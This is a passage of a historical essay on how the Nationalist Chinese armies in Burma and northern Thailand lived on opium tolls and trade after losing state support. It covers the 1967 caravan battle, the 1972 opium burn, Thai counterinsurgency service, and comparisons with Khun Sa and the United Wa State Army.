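Taiwan cut off the Third Army under Li Wenhuan and the Fifth Army under Duan Xiwen when they refused to join the airlift of spring 1961. Duan explained his men's reasons in a 1966 interview with the *New York Times*, which Cui quotes. Most of them came from Yunnan and had relatives there, and they hoped to go home once the Communists fell. They could reach Yunnan overland through Burma, whereas Taiwan lay across the sea. Most of the officers had also risen in irregular units, which Taiwan did not trust, and they expected to lose rank and influence there. They would also have lost their opium income.

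Li took about 1,400 men to Tham Ngob, in Fang district north of Chiang Mai. Duan took about 1,800 to Mae Salong, a mountain north of Chiang Rai. Pictures from History's *Thailand*, a picture-library caption, gives slightly higher figures of about 1,500 and just under 2,000. According to *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia*, both camps were a few miles from the Burmese border, and the Thai government consented to them. In public it called the soldiers civilian refugees and said that their units had broken up. The soldiers helped maintain this story by keeping to the mountains and wearing civilian clothes when they went into town.

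The magazine The World of Chinese describes Mae Salong under Duan as a semi-independent fiefdom that supported itself for nearly two decades through farming and opium. Little of the opium money seems to have reached ordinary families. A soldier's widow in her eighties told VICE that the village had been extremely poor and people lived off the rice, chillies and corn they grew.

### How far Taiwan let go

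The generals soon tried to regain their official status. In April 1962 Li called a conference at which the remnants of four Nationalist armies formed a joint force with Duan as acting commander. The appointment depended on recognition from Taipei, which never came, and the new force dissolved. Shan Herald quotes Gibson and Chen as saying that a month after the conference, two former Taiwanese special forces officers, Zhang Suquan and Liang Zhongying, left Duan's Fifth Army with about fifty others. The group joined Khun Sa, a rising local militia leader, and the two officers became his deputies. Taiwan's recognition apparently still mattered to these men, and without it Duan had trouble keeping trained officers.

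Taiwan's Intelligence Bureau, however, kept working in Burma. The Irrawaddy's *Human Stories From Myanmar's Cold War Frontier* (2025), a review of a book by the Taiwanese researcher Wen-Chin Chang, describes how the bureau ran spies from Myitkyina in the far north and directed guerrilla operations in Shan State. It worked mainly with Li's Third Army. How much it paid for this help is unknown, but Li still got some business from Taipei after officially losing its support.

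The bureau also used a separate unit under Ma Junguo, which moved between the Wa hills and northern Thailand, carrying out missions for Taiwan and trading drugs. According to Pictures from History, it had about 500 men and reported directly to Taiwan. Ma recruited young Yunnanese by falsely promising them an education in Taiwan, and many of them died on raids into Yunnan. The promise attracted recruits whom opium money alone might not have.

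These operations continued into the 1970s. The Communist Party of Burma, which had Chinese advisers and troops, took over the Wa hills early in the decade and forced the Nationalist agents there to abandon their bases. In November 1973 the American vice-consul in Chiang Mai told a British official that Ma had retired or resigned but that his successor was "still over-active". The official's note is in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file *Review of narcotics problem in Hong Kong* (1973). The vice-consul thought the Burmese communists were advancing on Kengtung more to stop the Taiwanese operation than to weaken the Burmese government.

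Taiwan also did aid work among the veterans' communities, though Cui gives few details. Aid to villages would have made life easier for retired soldiers, but it was not military supply.

Taiwan therefore did cut off ordinary pay and supplies, but the Third Army kept a connection with Taiwanese intelligence. The Fifth Army between 1962 and 1969, before Thailand began to supply it, is the best case for studying an army without a home government. Even then, Duan's men had a refuge on Thai soil, which Li Guohui's stranded regiment had lacked in 1950.

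### Tolls and radio posts

Duan told a British newspaper in 1967, in an interview quoted by VICE, that an army needed guns, that guns cost money, and that "in these mountains the only money is opium".

The move to Thailand changed how the armies earned money from opium. They had lost much of the territory where they had taxed villages, but they could still control the roads along which opium left Burma. They charged merchants about nine dollars a kilo to take opium into Thailand or Laos. They also ran caravans of 100 to 600 mules, the largest of which carried nearly 20 tons, and protected them with heavy machine guns and recoilless rifles.

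Thai policy also helped the Nationalists. In 1959 the government had banned growing and smoking opium, and many traders in the northern hills were leaving the business for fear of the police. *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* describes how the Nationalists took over part of this local trade while keeping their hold on Burmese opium. They are often said to have controlled 90 per cent of Burma's opium in these years. That is believable for exports but not for the whole crop, since users in Burma smoked or ate part of it.

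Between 1961 and 1969 the two armies built about twenty radio stations along the Salween, part of which forms the border between Burma and Thailand. The operators passed on border intelligence and news of opium shipments. Merchants from Shan State said Chinese soldiers inspected all cross-border trade. The radios allowed a small army to watch a long frontier, because a toll collector who knew a caravan's route and size in advance could send men to meet it.

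According to Cui, each station had a guard of 80 to 100 soldiers. Twenty stations would have needed 1,600 to 2,000 men, at least half of the two armies' combined strength of 3,200. Probably the stations did not all operate at once, or many of the guards were local recruits not counted in the usual totals.

There is no record of the toll revenue. If the armies collected $9 a kilo on only 100 tonnes a year, they would have received $900,000, or about $23 a month for each of 3,200 men. The American subsidy of 1951–52 had come to about $5 a month per man. Some of the toll money went to Thai officers and officials, and the generals surely kept some. Still, the tolls could probably have paid for a force of this size without any money from Taiwan.

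Merchants resented the charges. *The relation between the (Anti-Communist) Division in Kwo Kam and opium*, a history from the Kokang militia, says that Nationalist guerrillas had forced merchants to accept their protection since 1951. Shan rebels also began offering protection in 1958, and the fees became so high that merchants hardly made a profit. From 1959 to 1963 the Burmese government let Kokang merchants open sales agencies in Tachilek and other towns to deprive the guerrillas and rebels of this income. The militia's complaint about the fees is plausible, and merchants who paid under threat had good reason to look for another escort, but the militia competed with the Nationalists and wanted to look respectable.

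### The battle over a caravan in 1967

Khun Sa, whom Buchanan describes as the most dominant of the Shan State's strongmen, challenged the toll in February 1967. He announced that the Nationalists would have to pay him to move opium through the Wa country. He then bought 16 tons of opium in the Wa hills and Kokang and sent it towards Laos with about 800 guards. General Ouane Rattikone of the Lao army, who owned a refinery in the Mekong village of Ban Khwan, was to buy it for $500,000.

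Khun Sa refused to pay the Nationalist toll. At nine dollars a kilo, it would have come to about $144,000, or nearly 30 per cent of the sale price. If the sale went through, Khun Sa could arm another 1,000 men and match the Nationalists' strength, and other merchants might stop paying the toll.

The two armies tracked the caravan by radio and sent 700 to 1,000 men after it. They attacked as it left Kengtung, but its rear guard drove them off. The caravan crossed the Mekong in mid-July, and Khun Sa's men dug in behind the logs at Ouane's sawmill. The Nationalists followed on 24 July and demanded $250,000 to leave. Ouane told both sides to get out of Laos.

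Heavy fighting began at the end of the month. The next day six Lao aircraft began two days of bombing against both sides. Khun Sa's men fled across the river, leaving 82 dead and most of the opium. The Nationalists lost 70 men and 24 machine guns and retreated north until Lao infantry blocked their way. After about two weeks they reached a settlement with Ouane. In one account they paid him $7,500 to let them go, and in another he paid them their usual fee for the opium. On 19 August about 700 of them crossed into Thailand, where they resisted the Thai army's attempt to disarm them and went back to their camps.

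Ouane's soldiers collected the opium from the battlefield. Khun Sa later told Shan Herald that the general gave all of it back because he needed a large supplier. His account is hard to reconcile with the fact that more than half of his 2,000 men had deserted by late 1968.

The Nationalists could find a caravan, pursue it across two borders and punish its owner for not paying, but they could not stop 800 well-armed guards from getting the opium to the buyer. They also had no defence against six aircraft, and the general who commanded the aircraft took the opium from both sides. The toll therefore depended on merchants having weaker guards and on neighbouring governments not intervening.

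Historians disagree about how the battle affected the opium trade. McCoy thinks it strengthened the Nationalists' position inside the Shan States, while others say their control of the smuggling routes ended with it. McCoy is probably right about the next year or two, since Khun Sa was the main challenger and Burmese military intelligence soon jailed him. The Nationalists declined later, more because of Burmese policy than the battle. The government licensed local militias to fight rebels and let them trade opium in return, and by 1972 these militias ran the largest convoys. By then the Nationalists had only 300 or 400 men in Burma.

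*The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* explains that the battle also embarrassed Thailand, because newspapers had reported on a large armed force whose existence the Thai government denied. The Thai army began to supervise the camps more strictly and made the generals answerable for their men.

### A militia's monthly budget

British files contain a monthly budget, prepared by the commander's office of the Kokang militia, for an armed division financed by opium. The militia's leader, Lo Hsing-han, was then one of Burma's most notorious opium traffickers and held one of the government's licences. The budget could easily be mistaken for one from the Third or Fifth Army because the division called itself anti-Communist and included former Nationalist soldiers.

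The budget dates from about the end of 1972. *Illicit Opium Trafficking from Burma*, a Hong Kong memorandum by the Commissioner for Narcotics dated 23 January 1973, reports that Lo wanted to leave the opium business and had met Americans at the Thai border over the previous month. Lo gave them proposals for ending the trade, and his office listed what his soldiers would cost once they lost their opium income. The translator used a dollar sign, but the accompanying papers specify Burmese currency, so the amounts are in kyats.

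| Item | Kyats a month | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 365,360 | 15% |
| Food | 411,030 | 16% |
| Bedding and clothes | 182,680 | 7% |
| Medicine | 150,000 | 6% |
| Transport | 100,000 | 4% |
| Intelligence and related fees | 150,000 | 6% |
| Entertainment and special expenses | 200,000 | 8% |
| Weapons and ammunition | 400,000 | 16% |
| District and village offices | 552,000 | 22% |
| Total | 2,511,070 | 100% |

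The pay would have covered 4,567 men at 80 kyats a month each. The total is probably inflated, because Lo was asking for aid. Elsewhere in the same papers, his office put the monthly cost of maintaining the division, including ammunition, at a little over 1.4 million kyats.

Pay, food and clothing together took less than two-fifths of the total, and weapons took about a sixth. The militia also expected to support 24 district offices and 136 village offices, so it was paying for a local government as well as an army.

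On the last page of the budget, in another part of the FCO's *Review of narcotics problem in Hong Kong* (1973), the commander's office wrote that protection fees were its only income. Its area produced about 500 tonnes of opium a year, and it handled more than 70 per cent of the shipments. To raise even 1.4 million kyats a month from 350 tonnes, it would have had to charge about 48 kyats a kilo, roughly four times what some rebel groups charged opium convoys for passage. An army could live on protection fees alone only if it dominated the trade over a wide area. Lo could do this because the Burmese government left his convoys alone. The Nationalists did not have that advantage in Burma, and from about 1970 they relied increasingly on Thailand.

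### The opium purchase of 1972

In 1971 heroin was spreading among American soldiers in Vietnam, and the US government wanted Thailand to act against traffickers. The Nationalists were an obvious target because they brought opium into Thailand. General Kriangsak Chamanan, deputy chief of staff of Thailand's Supreme Command, proposed to resettle them if they gave up the trade.

The CIA doubted that the plan would work. Nelson (1971), in *Memorandum From the Chief of the Far East Division*, wrote that the troops had lived mainly on opium revenue for many years and were unlikely to give it up. He pointed out that the plan would not affect the 1971 crop and that the generals could find a reason to delay again in 1972. He also feared that the Burmese would learn of the American role and take it as proof of their old complaint that the United States supported these troops.

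Kriangsak met Li and Duan on 27 October 1971. They told him they had 14,000 *choi* of raw opium, or roughly 22 tonnes at about 1.6 kilos per *choi*. According to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Thailand* (1971), he made a one-time offer to buy all of it at the market price. He ordered them not to move any without his approval, and they promised to leave the trade. Kriangsak was already paying to feed and house the soldiers' families in Fang district and was short of money. He asked the Americans to pay for the opium, which the embassy valued at nearly $1 million.

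The United States gave Thailand 20.8 million baht, almost $1 million, and the Thais added 17 million baht, about $850,000. The generals were to hand over all their opium in return for land and the possibility of Thai citizenship. They delivered 26 tons, and Thai officials burned it near Chiang Mai on 7 March 1972.

The American money came to about $38 a kilo, close to the price the embassy had quoted in October. Li and Duan so sold several months' stock at the market price without having to find a buyer or move it past the police. Divided among 3,200 men, $1 million would have been about $310 each, or roughly five years of the old American subsidy. It is unclear how much reached the soldiers, because the money went to Thailand's resettlement programme.

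The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson alleged on 31 July that the generals had cheated. He wrote that the Nationalists had loaded a hundred mules with fodder, chemicals and only about 20 per cent opium, then passed off five tons of opium as 26 and collected more than $2 million. His column survives with Satchell (1972) in a CIA file of press clippings, *U.S. Drug Reports Differ*.

The US Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs (1972) replied the next day that its chemist had sampled each of the 319 bags and found opium in all of them, with no more plant debris than usual. The agency also showed reporters a film of the sampling and denied that there had been any $2 million payment.

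The agency's evidence is better than Anderson's, but it does not establish how pure the load was. A small sample from each bag could prove that the bag contained opium, but not how much. An informer told another of the agency's officials that the bags held 70 per cent opium and 30 per cent fodder. That much fodder would have been easier to hide than Anderson's 80 per cent adulteration. The hundred mules in Anderson's account are also a problem for it, since at the usual load of about 50 kilos each they could have carried only about five tonnes at a time. Most of what burned was probably opium, perhaps with some other material mixed in.

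Congressional investigators who visited that summer worried more about the precedent. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Heroin Problem and Southeast Asia* (1972) warned that buying the stock could encourage growers to produce more. A senior Thai official told the investigators that the Nationalists had actually brought 27 tons. Nobody had authorised money for the last ton, so officials ordered the soldiers to take it out of Thailand. The generals had declared only about 22 tonnes in October, so they had either hidden some of their stock or added to it after promising to stop trading.

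The investigators also learned that many officers and men had refused to accept the agreement. In October 1972, seven months after the fire, Zhang Suquan captured 400 mules and their merchandise from one of Lo Hsing-han's convoys as it returned north from the Thai border. Zhang, who had once served under Duan, returned another 130 mules that belonged to the Nationalists. Some Nationalists were apparently still travelling with the region's main opium convoys. The purchase removed one stock of opium, but the CIA had reason to doubt the generals' promise.

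### Fighting for Thailand

The Thai government considered the Nationalists useful long before it began to pay them. In 1961 it asked Taiwan's ambassador to deploy Nationalist troops in northern Thailand again, this time against communists in Laos and Burma. Duan encouraged this view, telling the *New York Times* in 1966, "We are the watchdog at the northern gate".

The Communist Party of Thailand began an armed revolt in 1965 and recruited heavily among the Hmong and Yao in the northern mountains. Government forces made little progress against it, and guerrillas assassinated the governor of Chiang Rai and other senior officials. Cui writes that the defence minister, Thanom Kittikachorn, approached Duan and Li at the end of 1969 and offered them supplies if they would fight. The generals took some time to decide. Refusing would have been risky, because their camps were on Thai land and they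 had nowhere else to take their families.

Thousands of Nationalist soldiers then served in the Volunteer Defence Corps, which had its headquarters in a police camp in Chiang Rai. Between 10 December 1970 and the end of 1975, they fought six large campaigns around Doi Yao and Doi Pha Mon, two mountain strongholds near the borders. A veteran of the Fifth Army recalled that the guerrillas slightly outnumbered the two armies. The guerrillas worked in groups of about ten, laying mines and cutting off water.

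The Nationalists captured some bases, but much of the communist force retreated into Laos and came back to attack again. Li Mi's army had used the Burmese border in the same way against the Chinese. From 1971 the government had Nationalist soldiers help build roads into the mountains so it could move troops and supplies there more easily. The guerrillas attacked the road crews, and the work lasted until 1979.

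A Thai observer estimated that without the Nationalists, Thailand would have needed at least two more divisions on the border. This explains why the government was willing to overlook so much opium. But according to the FCO file, the American vice-consul thought in late 1973 that the Nationalists were becoming a liability and that a failed operation could damage the careers of Kriangsak and the other Thai generals behind the arrangement.

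The last campaign was in Phetchabun in 1981, far south of the border camps. About 400 Nationalists joined a Thai offensive from January to April and captured the communist strongholds at Khao Ya and Khao Kho. Cui argues that the victory hastened the collapse of the Thai communists and that the Nationalists were vital in bringing the northern border under state control. Much of his evidence comes from the soldiers' own reports, veterans and a memorial museum, so he may exaggerate their importance. But a letter of commendation that the regional Thai army command sent them supports his claim that they took Khao Ya.

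### Thailand as a new sponsor

By the early 1970s, Thailand was doing much of what Taiwan had done for these troops. It sent them supplies, helped feed and house their families, and gave them land. It also decided whom they fought. In 1979 the Thai Supreme Command ordered the Nationalists to fight in Phetchabun, where they had no camps or caravan routes to defend. Their only obvious reason for going was to keep Thailand's protection.

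In the 1960s, Thailand gave the armies refuge and allowed them to sell opium, but there is no good evidence that it paid or supplied them as Taiwan had. The armies had to cover their own costs, and Thai officials took a share of their opium profits.

The refuge in Thailand was very important to the units even without a subsidy. Soldiers could return from Burma to camps that the Burmese army and the PLA were unlikely to attack. Their families could farm nearby, and their opium buyers were also in Thailand. After the battle in Laos, the survivors returned across the Mekong. The Thai army tried to disarm them but did not drive them out.

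Opium income therefore seems to have sustained the two armies for most of the 1960s, but only while a state let them live on its territory. They obtained permanent residence, which the income could not buy, by fighting for the Thai government and promising to give up the opium trade.

### From soldiers to villagers

After 1971 the Thai government settled the soldiers in 13 villages along the northern border, including Mae Salong and Tham Ngob. The villages had armed defence forces, and the government wanted the soldiers to develop the land and keep the guerrillas from returning. Veterans cleared the forest and cut the first roads by hand. A woman who grew up in Mae Salong told Cui that people stayed indoors after three or four in the afternoon because of wild animals.

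Duan went on acting as a kind of local government. Zhang Taihua, whose father died in battle when he was five, said Duan paid his school fees and living costs. The Thai authorities did not allow the children to study Chinese, and police often inspected the schools during the day, so the school moved its Chinese lessons to the evening.

The fighting ended in 1981, and the soldiers gradually became ordinary residents. Many veterans and their children obtained Thai identity cards. Mae Salong's economy came to depend on tea and on tourists, who still visit the army's old headquarters. By the end of the Cold War, the Thai state had taken control of the border districts that Duan and Li had guarded for it.

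The villagers kept a strong Chinese identity. When Cui interviewed some of them in 2018, most still supported Taiwan, though they enjoyed watching state television from mainland China. Mo Xianghai, a veteran's son who broke his leg fighting the Thai communists in 1980, said his pension was much lower than a Thai soldier's because he was a foreigner. He told Cui that he and the others had fought as Chinese who wanted to survive in Thailand, not as Thai soldiers.

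## Whether the opium trade replaced a home government

### The six functions after 1950

The men who settled in the Thai villages belonged to an army that had lost Yunnan in 1950, American support in 1952 and its place in Taiwan's forces in 1961. Opium helped the army survive these losses, but it replaced some of a home government's functions much better than others.

- Money. Opium largely replaced the treasury. The trade and local levies covered most of the army's costs by the late 1950s, and the tolls of the 1960s could probably have paid for the two units in Thailand.
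- Food. Opium money bought some rice, but the soldiers took much of what they ate from villages. In 1952, when they already had opium to sell, they were still trading guns for Karen rice.
- Weapons. Governments provided the first large stocks. Opium later gave the army the means to buy rifles and machine guns from dealers, though not aircraft or a reliable defence against them.
- Recruits. Opium income helped to keep men in the ranks but did less to bring them there. Many recruits were refugees from Yunnan, and others were villagers whom the soldiers conscripted.
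- Command and purpose. Opium supplied neither. Taiwan chose the commanders until 1961, and the joint force that the generals formed in 1962 broke up when Taipei did not recognise it.
- Protection. Thai policemen and officials let the opium through in return for a share of the profits. But the army could not buy a refuge from the Burmese and Chinese armies, and after 1961 it was safe from them only because Thailand let it stay.

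With opium money, the army could replace a home government's supplies only if someone nearby was willing to sell them. It bought rifles from dealers, rice from merchants and safe passage from policemen. It could not buy a province to retreat to, or the authority to appoint a general whom other generals would obey. Even safe passage depended on who held office, and the army had to find new partners when Phao fled in 1957.

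### Survival and the return to Yunnan

Opium was enough to sustain the army for a long time. Nationalist units held territory in Burma for eleven years, and some of those that moved to Thailand were still fighting in 1981. But the army originally aimed to retake Yunnan, and it never came close to doing so after the summer of 1951.

The army lost in Yunnan because no uprising came to its aid and because the PLA could bring in whole divisions by land. The timing does not support blaming opium. Officers who were making money in the hills had less reason to risk a war, but when the army lost, its opium business was still small and it had new American weapons.

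More opium money would not have solved either problem. The army could have earned at most about $4 million from the Thai trade in 1955, enough to pay more than 60,000 men for a year at the rate of the old American subsidy. That subsidy did not cover everything a soldier needed, but pay was not the main obstacle to an invasion.

Opium probably did make the officers less willing to try again. An army that lives on tolls and trade earns most when caravans are moving and farmers can tend their fields. Recent harvests in Myanmar, as Burma has been officially called since 1989, show how fighting can reduce yields. According to the United Nations drugs office's yearly estimate, *Myanmar Opium Survey 2025* (UNODC, 2025), farmers planted 17 per cent more land with poppy in 2025 but harvested only 1 per cent more opium. Fighting had made it hard for them to get fertiliser or reach distant fields. Average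 yields fell by 13 per cent, and by 27 per cent in northern Shan State.

In the 1960s Taiwan's Intelligence Bureau did much of the remaining work against China. Duan and Li, who had to support themselves, spent their effort on tolls and caravans, and neither built an army that could have retaken Yunnan.

### The case that opium was enough

Between the two evacuations, the army grew from perhaps 5,000 men to more than 7,000 with little visible help from Taiwan. After 1961 the Third and Fifth Armies went about eight years without regular pay from any state. Without income of their own, they would have had to disband or surrender in that time.

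Selling opium was also a more secure source of income than a patron. An army with a single sponsor can lose its whole budget if that sponsor stops paying, as Li Mi lost the American payments in 1952. When Phao fell, the army kept selling opium to other dealers in Thailand.

Opium income mattered even after Thailand began supplying the two armies. Thailand wanted Duan and Li for their experienced soldiers, whom opium had supported through the 1960s. In this account, opium filled the gap between two sponsors and kept the armies strong enough to attract the second.

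Research on foreign sponsors gives this argument some support. In *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups* (2011), Idean Salehyan, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and David Cunningham used data on many rebel groups and found that moderately strong ones were the most likely to receive help from other governments. Governments gain little from backing a very weak group, while a very strong one has less reason to accept a sponsor's conditions. Support was also more likely when the sponsor and the rebels' opponent were rivals.

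The American decision of 1950 fits this pattern well, since Li Mi's men had held together for most of a year and the United States was fighting China in Korea. The Thai decision fits less closely, because Thailand was hiring foreign soldiers against its own rebels rather than helping rebels against another state. But in both cases the army had to survive by itself before a government found a use for it.

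### The case that the army only changed sponsors

The opposite argument starts from the fact that the army always had some government that wanted it or at least tolerated it. The United States and Taiwan armed it at first, and Thailand let the weapons through, bought the opium and later took in the survivors.

From this point of view, the opium income was a kind of state support, because the army could sell in Chiang Mai only if Thai police and soldiers allowed it. Anderson makes a related objection in *Opium's Calculus*, an essay on why opium pays for rebellion in some parts of Myanmar and not in others. He calls Duan's remark that opium was the only money in the mountains disingenuous because it leaves out American and other funding.

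Anderson's objection is fair for 1951 and 1952, but by 1967, when Duan was speaking, opium probably was most of the money he had.

The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a sponsor. Phao was a customer for the army's opium, and there is no sign that he chose its enemies. Thailand was only a host in the 1960s, before it began to supply the soldiers and send them into battle. If customers and hosts count as sponsors, almost every armed group has one, because almost every group needs buyers and a place to stay. Under a narrower definition, in which a sponsor must pay or arm the force, the Third and Fifth Armies had no real sponsor for most of the 1960s, apart from the Third Army's work for Taiwanese intelligence.

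The sponsorship argument is stronger for territory than for money. The army found several ways to earn money, but after it lost its bases in Burma its only lasting refuge was in Thailand, and the Thai government could have closed the camps at any time.

### What would have happened without each support

Without American arms, the army would probably have survived as a smaller force. It had held together through most of 1950 and moved to Mong Hsat before the main deliveries began. The known American weapons would have cost about $480,000 at the later black-market price in Chiang Mai, and eight monthly payments came to another $600,000. At 1955 prices, the army could have earned the total by buying and reselling about 24 tonnes of opium.

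An established opium army could have managed that in a year or two, but Li Guohui's men could not have in 1950, when they were short of cash and ammunition and had no known arrangement with Phao. Without the Americans, fewer guerrilla bands would have joined Li Mi, and the attack on Yunnan would have been much smaller or would not have happened. The force might have come to resemble the local militias that later traded opium in the same hills.

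Losing the Thai buyers would have done far more damage. By the CIA's estimate for 1955, Thailand took three-fifths of Burma's opium. The rest went to Burmese users or left by sea from Rangoon, which the government controlled. The army could have sold some opium in Laos, as Khun Sa tried to do in 1967, but with fewer buyers to choose from, it would have had less bargaining power. Prices in Kengtung would also have fallen, since merchants there paid according to what the opium would bring further south. The troops would then have had to take still more from the villages.

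The opium was valuable because the armies could move it across the border into Thailand. A force with the same poppy fields but no open frontier would have been much poorer, so any argument that opium was enough to replace a home government has to include access to Thailand.

The Nationalists still had their opium business when the Chinese and Burmese armies attacked in 1960 and 1961, but they lost their bases in about three months. If Burma had been able to mount such a campaign in 1950, the regiment at Tachilek would probably not have lasted until the next harvest. Because Burma was fighting other wars, the Nationalists had the years they needed to build up their trade.

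The army could therefore have survived without American weapons, but as a smaller force. It needed both Burma's weakness in the 1950s and Thailand's cooperation, and it had little control over either.

### Khun Sa's army

Armed groups from the Shan hills are a useful comparison because they never had a distant home government to lose. Khun Sa became the richest of their leaders. Crisis Group's *Fractured Heartland* (2025) reports that he rebuilt his force after his release from prison in 1974, and that in 1983 it overran the headquarters of a rival Shan army. In 1985 he formed the Mong Tai Army, which had about 20,000 fighters at its peak. Buchanan cites McCoy's estimate that Khun Sa was taking in more than $200 million a year from opium by the early 1990s. He also governed a base area with over 10,000 people.

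That income would have been $10,000 a year per soldier, compared with about $60 under the American subsidy of 1951–52. American prices had risen between fivefold and sixfold since then, so Khun Sa had roughly thirty times as much per man after adjusting for inflation. The estimate is of gross revenue and may be too high, but he clearly had enough money for an army.

Khun Sa nevertheless surrendered in January 1996. The military government had let a rival force, the United Wa State Army (UWSA), send troops south on the understanding that it could keep whatever land it took, and Thailand was restricting his trade. His own men were also losing faith in him. His Mong Tai Army used the language of Shan nationalism, but most of its leaders were ethnic Chinese, and Shan officers came to believe that he had no real interest in their cause. In return for surrendering, he received an amnesty, a secure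 house in Rangoon, business concessions and a promise that Burma would not extradite him to the United States.

Khun Sa had solved the problem of funding his army more completely than the Nationalists ever did, but he failed to keep a secure refuge and a purpose that his soldiers believed in. A group of Shan nationalists in his army refused to surrender with him and formed what became the Restoration Council of Shan State. It still exists, though rival armies pushed it back towards the Thai border in 2022. Their cause evidently held these soldiers together after his opium business had gone.

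The traders who had financed the opium business also moved their investments. In southern Shan State, they shifted from the Nationalists' networks to Khun Sa's army, then to the UWSA, and increasingly to militias close to the Burmese army, according to a 2015 study by the political economist Patrick Meehan that Shan Herald Agency for News' *Fortifying or Fragmenting the State?* summarises. They supported whoever could best protect their access to opium and the border. A government may have political reasons to keep paying a losing army so that it can recover. These investors had no such reason, so an army that relied on them could lose money and territory at the same time.

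Meehan also describes Burmese army units collecting opium tax through village headmen in the 1990s, much as the Nationalists had. These soldiers had a home government, but it had told them to live off the land. An army's reliance on opium income is therefore weak evidence that it has no home government.

### The communists and the United Wa State Army

Like the Nationalists, the Communist Party of Burma tried to make up for lost foreign support with drugs. China greatly increased its aid to the party in the late 1960s and later cut much of it. Anderson writes that the party had at first rejected opium money on principle but turned to it as Chinese funding fell. One of its officers set up its first heroin refineries in the mid-1970s, so the change seems to have begun before Deng Xiaoping took control in Beijing in 1978 and China's relations with the party cooled further.

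Drug income did not save the party. In January 1987 it lost Panghsai, a border crossing into Yunnan where it had taxed trade, and Anderson considers this the fatal blow. In 1989 its soldiers, mostly from ethnic minorities, mutinied against its Burman leaders. Most of the troops stayed where they were and reorganised as separate ethnic armies, the largest being the UWSA. Like the Nationalist units, they remained armed after the political project they had been armed for ended.

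The military government quickly offered the new armies ceasefires and let them run their own territory and businesses. The UWSA has avoided war with the government ever since. It used the fight against Khun Sa to gain a second territory on the Thai border, west of Tachilek. Between 1999 and 2002 it forced about 100,000 Wa civilians to move there from the north and drove out Shan and Lahu residents. The Wa leaders could bring their own population with them, while Li Mi had only been able to recruit or conscript people who already lived around his bases.

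USIP's *The United Wa State Army and Burma's Peace Process* (2019) puts the UWSA's strength at 20,000 to 25,000 fighters, while The Nation's *Red Wa* gives more than 30,000 in a northern territory of about 600,000 people. If the higher figure is right, about one person in twenty there is a soldier. USIP says the army is well equipped because it has modern weapons from China. In August 2026, ISDP (2026), a Swedish research institute, mentioned reports that these included helicopters and air-to-air missiles, unlike anything the opium armies had in the 1950s.

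The UWSA no longer depends on opium alone for income. In The Irrawaddy's *Book Review* of Patrick Winn's *Narcotopia*, the analyst David Scott Mathieson lists jade, tin and casinos among its businesses, and thinks it is now mainly an investor in the methamphetamine trade. USIP called it the largest drug trafficking organisation in Southeast Asia, but Mathieson argues that serious research does not support treating it as the region's main drug producer. Either way, its leaders have more sources of income than Li Mi had.

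Opium is still a large business in Shan State. UNODC estimates that Myanmar produced about 1,010 tons in 2025, with a range of 822 to 1,340, and that 88 per cent of the poppy land was in Shan State. The fastest growth was in the east, where Li Mi once had his headquarters. Farmers received about $365 a kilo for dry opium, roughly twice the 1955 price after inflation. They earned 32 per cent of the value of the opium and heroin economy, while exports, excluding what farmers were paid, accounted for 61 per cent. Most of the money is therefore still in moving and processing the drug, although more armed groups now compete for it.

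Myanmar was the world's largest known source of illicit opium in 2025, but it probably no longer is. Afghanistan's output rose fivefold in 2026 to just under 1,500 tonnes, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026).

Analysts disagree about how far the UWSA depends on China. Taipei Times (2019) described the Wa as clients of a larger state that controls them, though with strong local pride. ISP-Myanmar's *Managing the Margins* (2026) calls China's policy "tolerant containment", meaning that China accepts the army and trades with its territory but steps in when the army threatens Chinese interests. It rejects the view that China sponsors the group as a proxy. Mathieson credits the building of the Wa state mainly to the Wa themselves, with help from China and from Burma's grant of autonomy.

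Events since 2024 have tested these views. The UWSA had been supplying weapons to other ethnic armies, whose offensive took much of northern Shan State from the military government. China feared the government would collapse and told the Wa to stop arming them. Eleven Media's *China eases Wa border restrictions after UWSA halts arms support* dates the first restrictions at the Wa border gates to August 2024, during the offensive's second phase. A Wa official quoted in Shan Herald Agency for News' *UWSA OPTING OUT OF SUPPORTER ROLE* said China had also frozen billions of dollars belonging to Wa institutions, companies and individuals.

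The UWSA held out for about a year. In August 2025 it declared that it would give no more weapons, equipment or money to any organisation. MoeMaKa's *UWSA's Declaration to Three Northern Ethnic Armed Groups* (2025) treats this as an implicit admission that it had given such support before. China then eased the restrictions, and shops reopened and construction resumed in the Wa towns.

This supports ISP-Myanmar's account better than the view that the Wa are China's puppet. If China had fully controlled the Wa, they would not have resisted for a year, and China would not have needed to freeze their money. But the episode also shows how a rich armed group can remain dependent on its neighbour. Much of the Wa's wealth was within China's reach, and they relied on trade across the border for ordinary goods.

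The Wa army's position in 2026 is still secure. Its leaders met the government in Naypyitaw on 3 and 4 August for talks on autonomy, drugs and online scams, as Burma News International's *Myanmar Junta, Wa Armed Group Hold Talks on Regional Autonomy* reported. They have long wanted a full Wa state within Myanmar. That aim is much easier to combine with survival than Li Mi's was, because the Wa already hold the land they want to govern.

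| Force | Approximate strength | Main income | Most important outside state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Mi's army, 1952–53 | 12,000 | Opium, levies and foreign aid | Taiwan | Partial evacuation |
| Third and Fifth Armies, 1960s | 3,200 | Opium tolls and trade | Thailand, as host | Thai service, then settlement |
| Mong Tai Army, early 1990s | 20,000 | Opium and heroin | Thailand, as market | Surrender in 1996 |
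| United Wa State Army, 2020s | 20,000 to more than 30,000 | Drugs, mining, casinos and trade | China | Still in control of its territory |

The table does not isolate the effect of Chinese support, because the Wa also have a large population and a ceasefire. RANE's *The United Wa State Army’s Uncertain Future* (2013) compares the Wa army more directly with Khun Sa's. Both armies grew until Burma, Thailand and the United States considered them a threat. RANE argues that Chinese influence helped to shield the Wa by limiting American and Thai power in the area, and that the Wa's willingness to replace poppies with other crops also helped. Khun Sa had no comparable protector when his neighbours turned against him.

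### Outside money and the treatment of villagers

The Nationalists' violence towards villagers raises the question of whether their sources of income encouraged it. Jeremy Weinstein's *Inside Rebellion* (2007) is the best-known study of how rebels' funding affects their treatment of civilians. Weinstein compared rebel organisations in Uganda, Mozambique and Peru, using interviews with nearly 200 fighters and civilians. In Peru he compared the main Shining Path organisation with its branch in a coca-growing valley.

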